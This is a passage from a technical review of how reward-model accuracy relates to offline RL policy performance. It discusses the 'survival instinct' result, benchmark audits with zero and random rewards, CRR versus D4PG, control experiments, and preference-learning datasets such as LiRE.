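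Direct evidence from offline RL is scarcer and mixed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared reward models on 12 tasks from the D4RL benchmark. The models differed markedly in how well they predicted held-out preferences, but the offline policies trained with them performed about equally well. This may be due more to the data than to the reward models, because policies can do well on many of these datasets without accurate rewards, as Shin and colleagues had shown with a constant reward.

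The choice of reward model made a clear difference on real robots. *RynnValue* (2026) introduces a reward model that predicts the time left in a task. Across four tasks, offline RL succeeded in 82.5% of attempts with RynnValue's rewards and 63.8% with Robometer's, compared with 23.8% for imitation alone.

A team choosing between Robometer and RynnValue by accuracy would have picked Robometer, which did worse in these offline experiments. In tests by Liang, Lin and colleagues, Robometer judged the direction of progress correctly 81% of the time, and the two RynnValue models about 66%. The RynnValue models had a slightly higher F-score for detecting falls, 0.24 against 0.21. Comparing two reward models on different tasks can't establish which measure is better, and the RynnValue team was testing its own model.

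### Language models

Researchers have studied this question most closely for language models, which learn online. The model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly. This happens when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to write, which leaves little signal for training. A less accurate reward model that separates those answers more widely can work better. In one group of eight reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), accuracy scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best one. *When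 Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on that benchmark predicted training results much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training. Even a well-chosen test set goes out of date during online training, because the answers change as the model learns. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a small artificial example, where an initially accurate reward model quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved away from the original data. Offline RL avoids this problem because the reward model scores only recorded timesteps, and a team can test it on a labeled random sample of them.

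## Why offline policies can succeed with wrong rewards

An offline policy can do well even when its rewards contain no information about the task, so a good policy is weak evidence of a good reward model. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On recordings of a partly trained hopper, an offline RL algorithm called ATAC scored 85 with the true rewards and between 91 and 94 with the wrong ones. Behavioural cloning scored 53 on the same data.

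An online agent with the reversed reward would probably learn to fall over at once, because every step forward would lower its total reward. Li and colleagues explain the offline result by noting that pessimism discourages a policy from leaving the data, and that in some datasets staying in the data requires behaving well.

### Staying where the data is

A pessimistic critic gives low values to unrecorded actions, and these low values spread backwards to the states that lead to them. A recorded action therefore also gets a low value if it tends to lead to a state where the recordings stop. As a result, the learner comes to prefer actions that keep it in recorded states for a long time. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. Behavioural cloning lacks this preference, so it copies the action just before a crash just as it copies any other.

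Survival is useful only if the episodes that continue are the good ones. This happens when failed episodes end early, for example because a robot falls or an operator steps in. It also happens when only experts were recorded, since a policy can then stay in the data only by acting like an expert.

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small grid containing a key, worth 1, and lava, worth −1. Recordings end when the agent touches lava or when a time limit is reached, except that an agent at the key can stay there indefinitely. The recorded behaviour is poor and misses part of the grid. A pessimistic learner nevertheless found the same route to the key with all three wrong rewards, while behavioural cloning failed.

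To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the learner plans 20 steps ahead and counts −1 for every step that the recordings don't cover. It gets the reward for touching the key or the lava only once, and random rewards average 0.5 per step.

| Route | Steps covered | Value with zero rewards | With random rewards | With reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch lava at step 4 | 4 | −16 | −14 | −15 |
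| Wander until the limit at step 10 | 10 | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| Reach the key and stay | 20 | 0 | 10 | −1 |

The key has the highest value in every column. When the rewards are reversed, the agent receives a reward of 1 for touching lava but loses far more from the 16 missing steps that follow.

The result depends on how the learner treats the end of a recording. If it treated touching lava as the end of the task, with zero reward afterwards, that route would be worth 1 with reversed rewards and the learner would choose it.

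### The theorem

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the logged data, $r$ the true reward and $\tilde r$ the reward given to the learner. $V_f^\pi$ is the expected discounted total of a quantity $f$ under policy $\pi$. Define a cost $c_\mu(s,a)$ that is 1 if the data never contains action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

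$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_\mu}^\pi \le 0.$$

The policy collects as much of the given reward as it can without taking actions that are not in the data. The algorithm does not state this constraint, but strong pessimism has the same effect. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the given rewards can favour one policy over another by at most 200. If the learner values an unrecorded action at −20,000, a policy with more than a 1% chance of taking such an action at the start loses more than the given rewards can offset.

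The other half of the argument is about the data. A dataset is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a set of rewards if, for every $\tilde r$ in the set, any policy that solves the constrained problem to within $\delta$ satisfies

$$V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^\pi \le \epsilon + O(\delta),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward and $O(\delta)$ is an error at most proportional to $\delta$. A small $\epsilon$ means that nearly every policy that stays in the data and does well by the given reward is also good at the real task. If the data comes from the best policy itself, $\epsilon$ is 0.

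The theorem combines the two halves. With high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\hat\pi} \le \epsilon + O(\iota),$$

where $\iota$ shrinks as the learner becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows. The policy also has only a small chance of leaving the data. Li and colleagues describe offline RL as "doubly robust", because it can succeed if either the rewards are right or the data has a positive bias.

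The theorem requires the data to cover everything the best policy does, and it doesn't account for how hard it is in practice to find a policy that survives. The researchers prove that ATAC and several other algorithms are pessimistic enough, but they don't prove this for CRR, CQL or IQL. The definition of positive bias also assumes much of the conclusion, that staying in the data leads to good behaviour, so a team can't use the theorem to check whether its own dataset has this property.

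Li and colleagues suggest measuring the bias by training policies on the three wrong rewards and taking the worst true return, $J_{\min}$. If $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, the measured bias is

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - J_{\min},\, 0\}}.$$

With an expert's score of 100 as the best, ATAC's worst score of 91.5 on the hopper data gives a bias of about 12. Measuring this bias requires running the policies and scoring them with the true reward, so a team with only logged data can't do it.

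### Where the effect holds

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on simulated tasks, roughly 6,600 of them to choose settings. They compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, IQL and CQL are more widely used, and the decision transformer predicts actions from a requested return. Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL and fifteen from Meta-World.

The table shows ATAC's scores on some of the D4RL locomotion datasets. "Medium-replay" data is an agent's training history up to a medium level of skill, and "medium-expert" data mixes recordings from a medium agent and an expert.

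| Data | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
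| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The effect is strongest on the hopper's medium data, where an episode ends if the hopper falls and returns rise almost in proportion to episode length. ATAC's policies stayed up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps with each wrong reward, compared with 808 steps with the true reward and 541 for cloning. A policy that only stays up still gets a good return, because the true reward gives 1 for every step the hopper stays up, plus an amount for forward speed.

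On the medium-replay data, policies trained with wrong rewards still outperform behavior cloning but do much worse than policies trained with the true reward. This data comes from an agent's training history, which contains many ways to stay upright, some of them slow, and an incentive to survive doesn't favor the faster ones.

HalfCheetah never falls, and all its episodes last 1,000 steps. Wrong rewards do no better than behaviour cloning on its medium data. They do much worse on its medium-expert data, because that data contains both medium and expert running and only a reward can show which is better. The expert data avoids this problem because it contains only good behaviour.

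The Meta-World results vary more between tasks. Each dataset had 10 recordings from a scripted expert and 100 from the same script with random noise added to its actions. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of attempts with the true reward and 83% to 92% with wrong rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. But on the drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded in 72% of attempts with the true reward and 35% to 69% with wrong rewards, compared with 88% for cloning.

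### What changed besides the rewards

Li and colleagues altered some of the data in ways that made survival more useful. In the Meta-World tasks, they ended each episode at success and marked the final state as one the robot could stay in forever. They note that the original version, in which every episode lasts 500 steps, generally has no positive bias.

For the hopper and walker, the experiments with wrong rewards used data from which the transitions where the robot fell had been deleted. If those transitions had stayed, a policy could have kept within the recorded data by falling. The main comparison therefore changes both the rewards and the data. To separate their effects, another experiment trained policies with the true reward on the data without falls.

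| Algorithm and medium data | True reward, all data | True reward, no falls | Zero reward, no falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| IQL, hopper | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 |
| CQL, hopper | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| ATAC, walker | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| IQL, walker | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 |
| CQL, walker | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Deleting the falls hardly affected ATAC, so its success with wrong rewards is genuine. On the walker, the deletion alone ruined CQL's policy. CQL scored as badly with perfect rewards as it did with zero rewards (2.0), so the low score isn't evidence that CQL needs good rewards. The researchers suggest that training becomes less stable when the data has no final states.

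The policies trained on wrong rewards also benefited indirectly from the true reward. For each dataset and each kind of reward, the researchers tried up to four settings, most of which controlled the degree of pessimism, and kept the one with the best true score. They then retrained with new random seeds. A team without a simulator can't choose settings this way, and even with a simulator the choice can be unreliable. On one hopper dataset with random rewards, PSPI averaged 101 over the two tuning runs but 59 over the ten final ones.

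### Choosing what stays in the data

The survival instinct could be used deliberately. If the data contains only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data, the theorem implies that a pessimistic learner will rarely do anything unsafe. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated navigation datasets by removing every transition that incurred a safety cost and training ATAC on the rest with the true rewards. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised safety method for each task, trained on the full data, did so on seven. However, ATAC far exceeded the limit on the four tasks that involved driving in circles, so filtering the data does not guarantee safety in practice.

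Because offline policies depend on their data, even a correct reward may not lead to good behaviour if the recordings mostly show behaviour the designers don't want. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in a dataset could similarly persist after someone relabels it with a different reward.

Their results also complicate the case for large, varied datasets. More variety can raise the best return offline RL could reach with a correct reward, but it also gives the policy more ways to survive while doing the wrong thing. A semi-supervised pipeline reuses recordings made for other purposes, so staying within the data usually gives the policy little guidance on the new task, and it has to rely on the reward model instead.

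### An earlier audit of the benchmarks

Shin and colleagues had found a similar problem when they looked for datasets to test learned rewards on. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies with AWR.

| Data | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 |
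| HalfCheetah, medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

Policies trained with uninformative rewards did almost as well as those trained with true rewards on HalfCheetah's medium data, but in the medium maze they did worse than acting at random. The maze data shows a ball travelling between random places. A policy can therefore stay close to the data wherever it moves the ball, so it needs an informative reward to learn which destination matters.

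Shin and colleagues attribute the good scores on expert data to offline RL's similarity to behavioural cloning. The HalfCheetah expert results are poor evidence for this, because AWR evidently failed to learn from the expert data with any of the three rewards. Its returns were all near 500, about an eighth of what it achieved on medium data. The later ATAC results on expert data support the claim much better.

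The paper also proves that AWR with zero rewards is exactly behavioural cloning. AWR copies each recorded action with weight

$$\exp\left(\frac{\mathcal{R} - V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the return that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ is a constant. With zero rewards, $\mathcal R$ and $V$ are both 0, so every weight is 1.

A nonzero constant reward can be informative if episodes differ in length. If every step gives a reward of 1, an action followed by 300 more steps has a higher return than one followed by 50. This probably explains the results on the hopper's random data, where the average reward did as well as the true one and zero did much worse. HalfCheetah's episodes are all equally long, and the average reward and zero gave similar returns there. The random rewards in the ATAC experiments average 0.5, so they also favour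 longer episodes.

The proof for AWR suggests that learners can tolerate wrong rewards in different ways. Like AWR, IQL copies recorded actions with weights based on estimated values, so it should also reduce to cloning when rewards are zero. On the hopper's medium data, IQL scored 53.1 with zero rewards, and cloning scored 53.3. ATAC scored 94.0 on the same data, so it must be doing more than imitating, and long-term survival is a good explanation.

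### Copying recorded actions limits the damage

An algorithm's policy update can also make it tolerant of reward errors, even without a helpful bias in the data. The main evidence is a comparison of D4PG and CRR on the simulated arm. D4PG failed with learned rewards, but when Konyushkova and colleagues gave CRR the same learned reward, CRR's returns stayed close to those it achieved with the true reward on all four tasks.

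CRR uses rewards only to train its critic, and its policy then learns to copy recorded actions, giving some more weight than others. D4PG instead adjusts its policy's action in whichever direction increases the critic's value estimate, even if the dataset doesn't contain the resulting action.

Suppose a state has two recorded actions with true values of 1.0 and 0.8, but reward errors make the critic rate them at 0.7 and 0.9. The softer version of CRR, with its temperature set to 1, gives the worse action about 1.22 times the weight of the better one. If the actions are equally common in the data, the policy takes the worse one 55% of the time and loses 0.11 on average compared with always taking the better one. Plain cloning loses 0.10. The stricter version of CRR might copy only the worse action and lose 0.2, which is the most it can lose here by copying recorded actions. D4PG can lose more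 because it can choose unrecorded actions, and the critic might give a value of 3 to one that knocks the block off the table.

Konyushkova and colleagues offer the difference in policy updates as an "intuitive explanation" and say that it needs further investigation. Their experiment can't confirm this explanation, because D4PG also lacks any pessimism about unrecorded actions. Adding pessimism to D4PG's critic without changing its policy update would help separate the two possible causes. D4PG did work with sketched rewards on Cabi and colleagues' real robot, where the data was more varied and annotators corrected reward delusions between rounds.

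A method can also tolerate wrong rewards without relying on copying recorded actions. ATAC starts with a period of cloning but then changes its policy to raise the critic's values, and it was more robust to wrong rewards than IQL on most of the hopper and walker data.

### Testing whether the reward model helped

To show that a reward model helped, an experiment needs to train the same algorithm on the same data with uninformative rewards. Li and colleagues recommend such controls for any test of offline RL. A simple measure of the reward model's contribution would be

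$$\frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{control}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{control}}},$$

where each $J$ is the true return of a policy trained with that reward, and the control is the best of the uninformative ones. In the medium maze, the policy that Shin and colleagues trained on actively selected comparisons had a return of about 122. The control is 34.5 and the true reward gives 134.6, so the learned reward accounts for 88% of the possible gain. On the hopper's medium data, the control beats the true reward, so there is no gain to measure.

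Only some studies of learned rewards include controls with zero or random rewards. Shin and colleagues used such controls to select five D4RL datasets on which policies trained with uninformative rewards did badly. Konyushkova and colleagues compared their methods with cloning, flat labels and true rewards, but not with zero or random rewards. Yu and colleagues' UDS isn't such a control, because it assigns zero rewards only to unlabelled data and keeps the true rewards for the rest.

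Żołna and colleagues cloned all the episodes, which is close to a control with zero rewards because the softer version of CRR should then weight all recorded actions equally, as AWR does. Relative to this cloning baseline, ORIL's reward model provided about half of the possible gain on both sliding and stacking.

In the arm data of Konyushkova and colleagues, episodes stopped 20 steps after success, so successful episodes were shorter than failed ones. If the learner assumes that no reward follows the end of an episode, a constant reward of −1 would favour success without indicating what success looks like, and a constant reward of +1 would favour failure. Zero rewards alone would therefore not be a sufficient control. Testing both constants as well would show how much of a policy's success could come from episode length.

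The control also has to use the same learner. Luo, Lyu and their colleagues tested similarity rewards on nine locomotion datasets, all of which Li and colleagues also used, so the corresponding scores can be added up.

| Learner | True rewards | Zero rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 663 | 439 |
| ATAC | 759 | 630 |

With IQL and one demonstration, optimal transport scored 686 and nearest neighbour scored 713. Both are far above 439, so the similarity rewards probably provided useful information, though their accuracy is unknown. With ATAC, a score of 630 would not be evidence of a useful reward. The comparison is rough because the studies used different code and the zero-reward runs left out the falls.

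### Datasets on which rewards matter

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces new datasets because policies can do well on D4RL with wrong rewards. The datasets contain the training histories of online agents on Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite. Survival helps least on varied data of this kind.

They then used IQL to compare ways of learning rewards from preferences, with the preferences simulated from the hidden true reward. On eight Meta-World tasks, policies trained on the true reward succeeded in 86% of attempts on average. Policies trained on a standard reward model learned from 500 preferences averaged 40%, and doubling the number of preferences raised this only to 44%.

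Their method, LiRE, makes two changes. It places each new clip in a ranked list by comparing it with clips already there, so one answer implies the order of many other pairs. It also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the clips' total rewards. With 500 preferences, the ranked list alone raised the average to 46%, the new formula alone raised it to 54%, and both together raised it to 75%.

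These large differences make the datasets more useful for comparing reward models than the D4RL tasks on which models of different accuracy produced equally good policies, though some tasks are more useful than others. On closing a box, the standard model reached 10% and the true reward 93%, which leaves plenty of room for a better reward model. On opening a drawer, the figures were 98% and 100%, so a better reward model could hardly improve the result.
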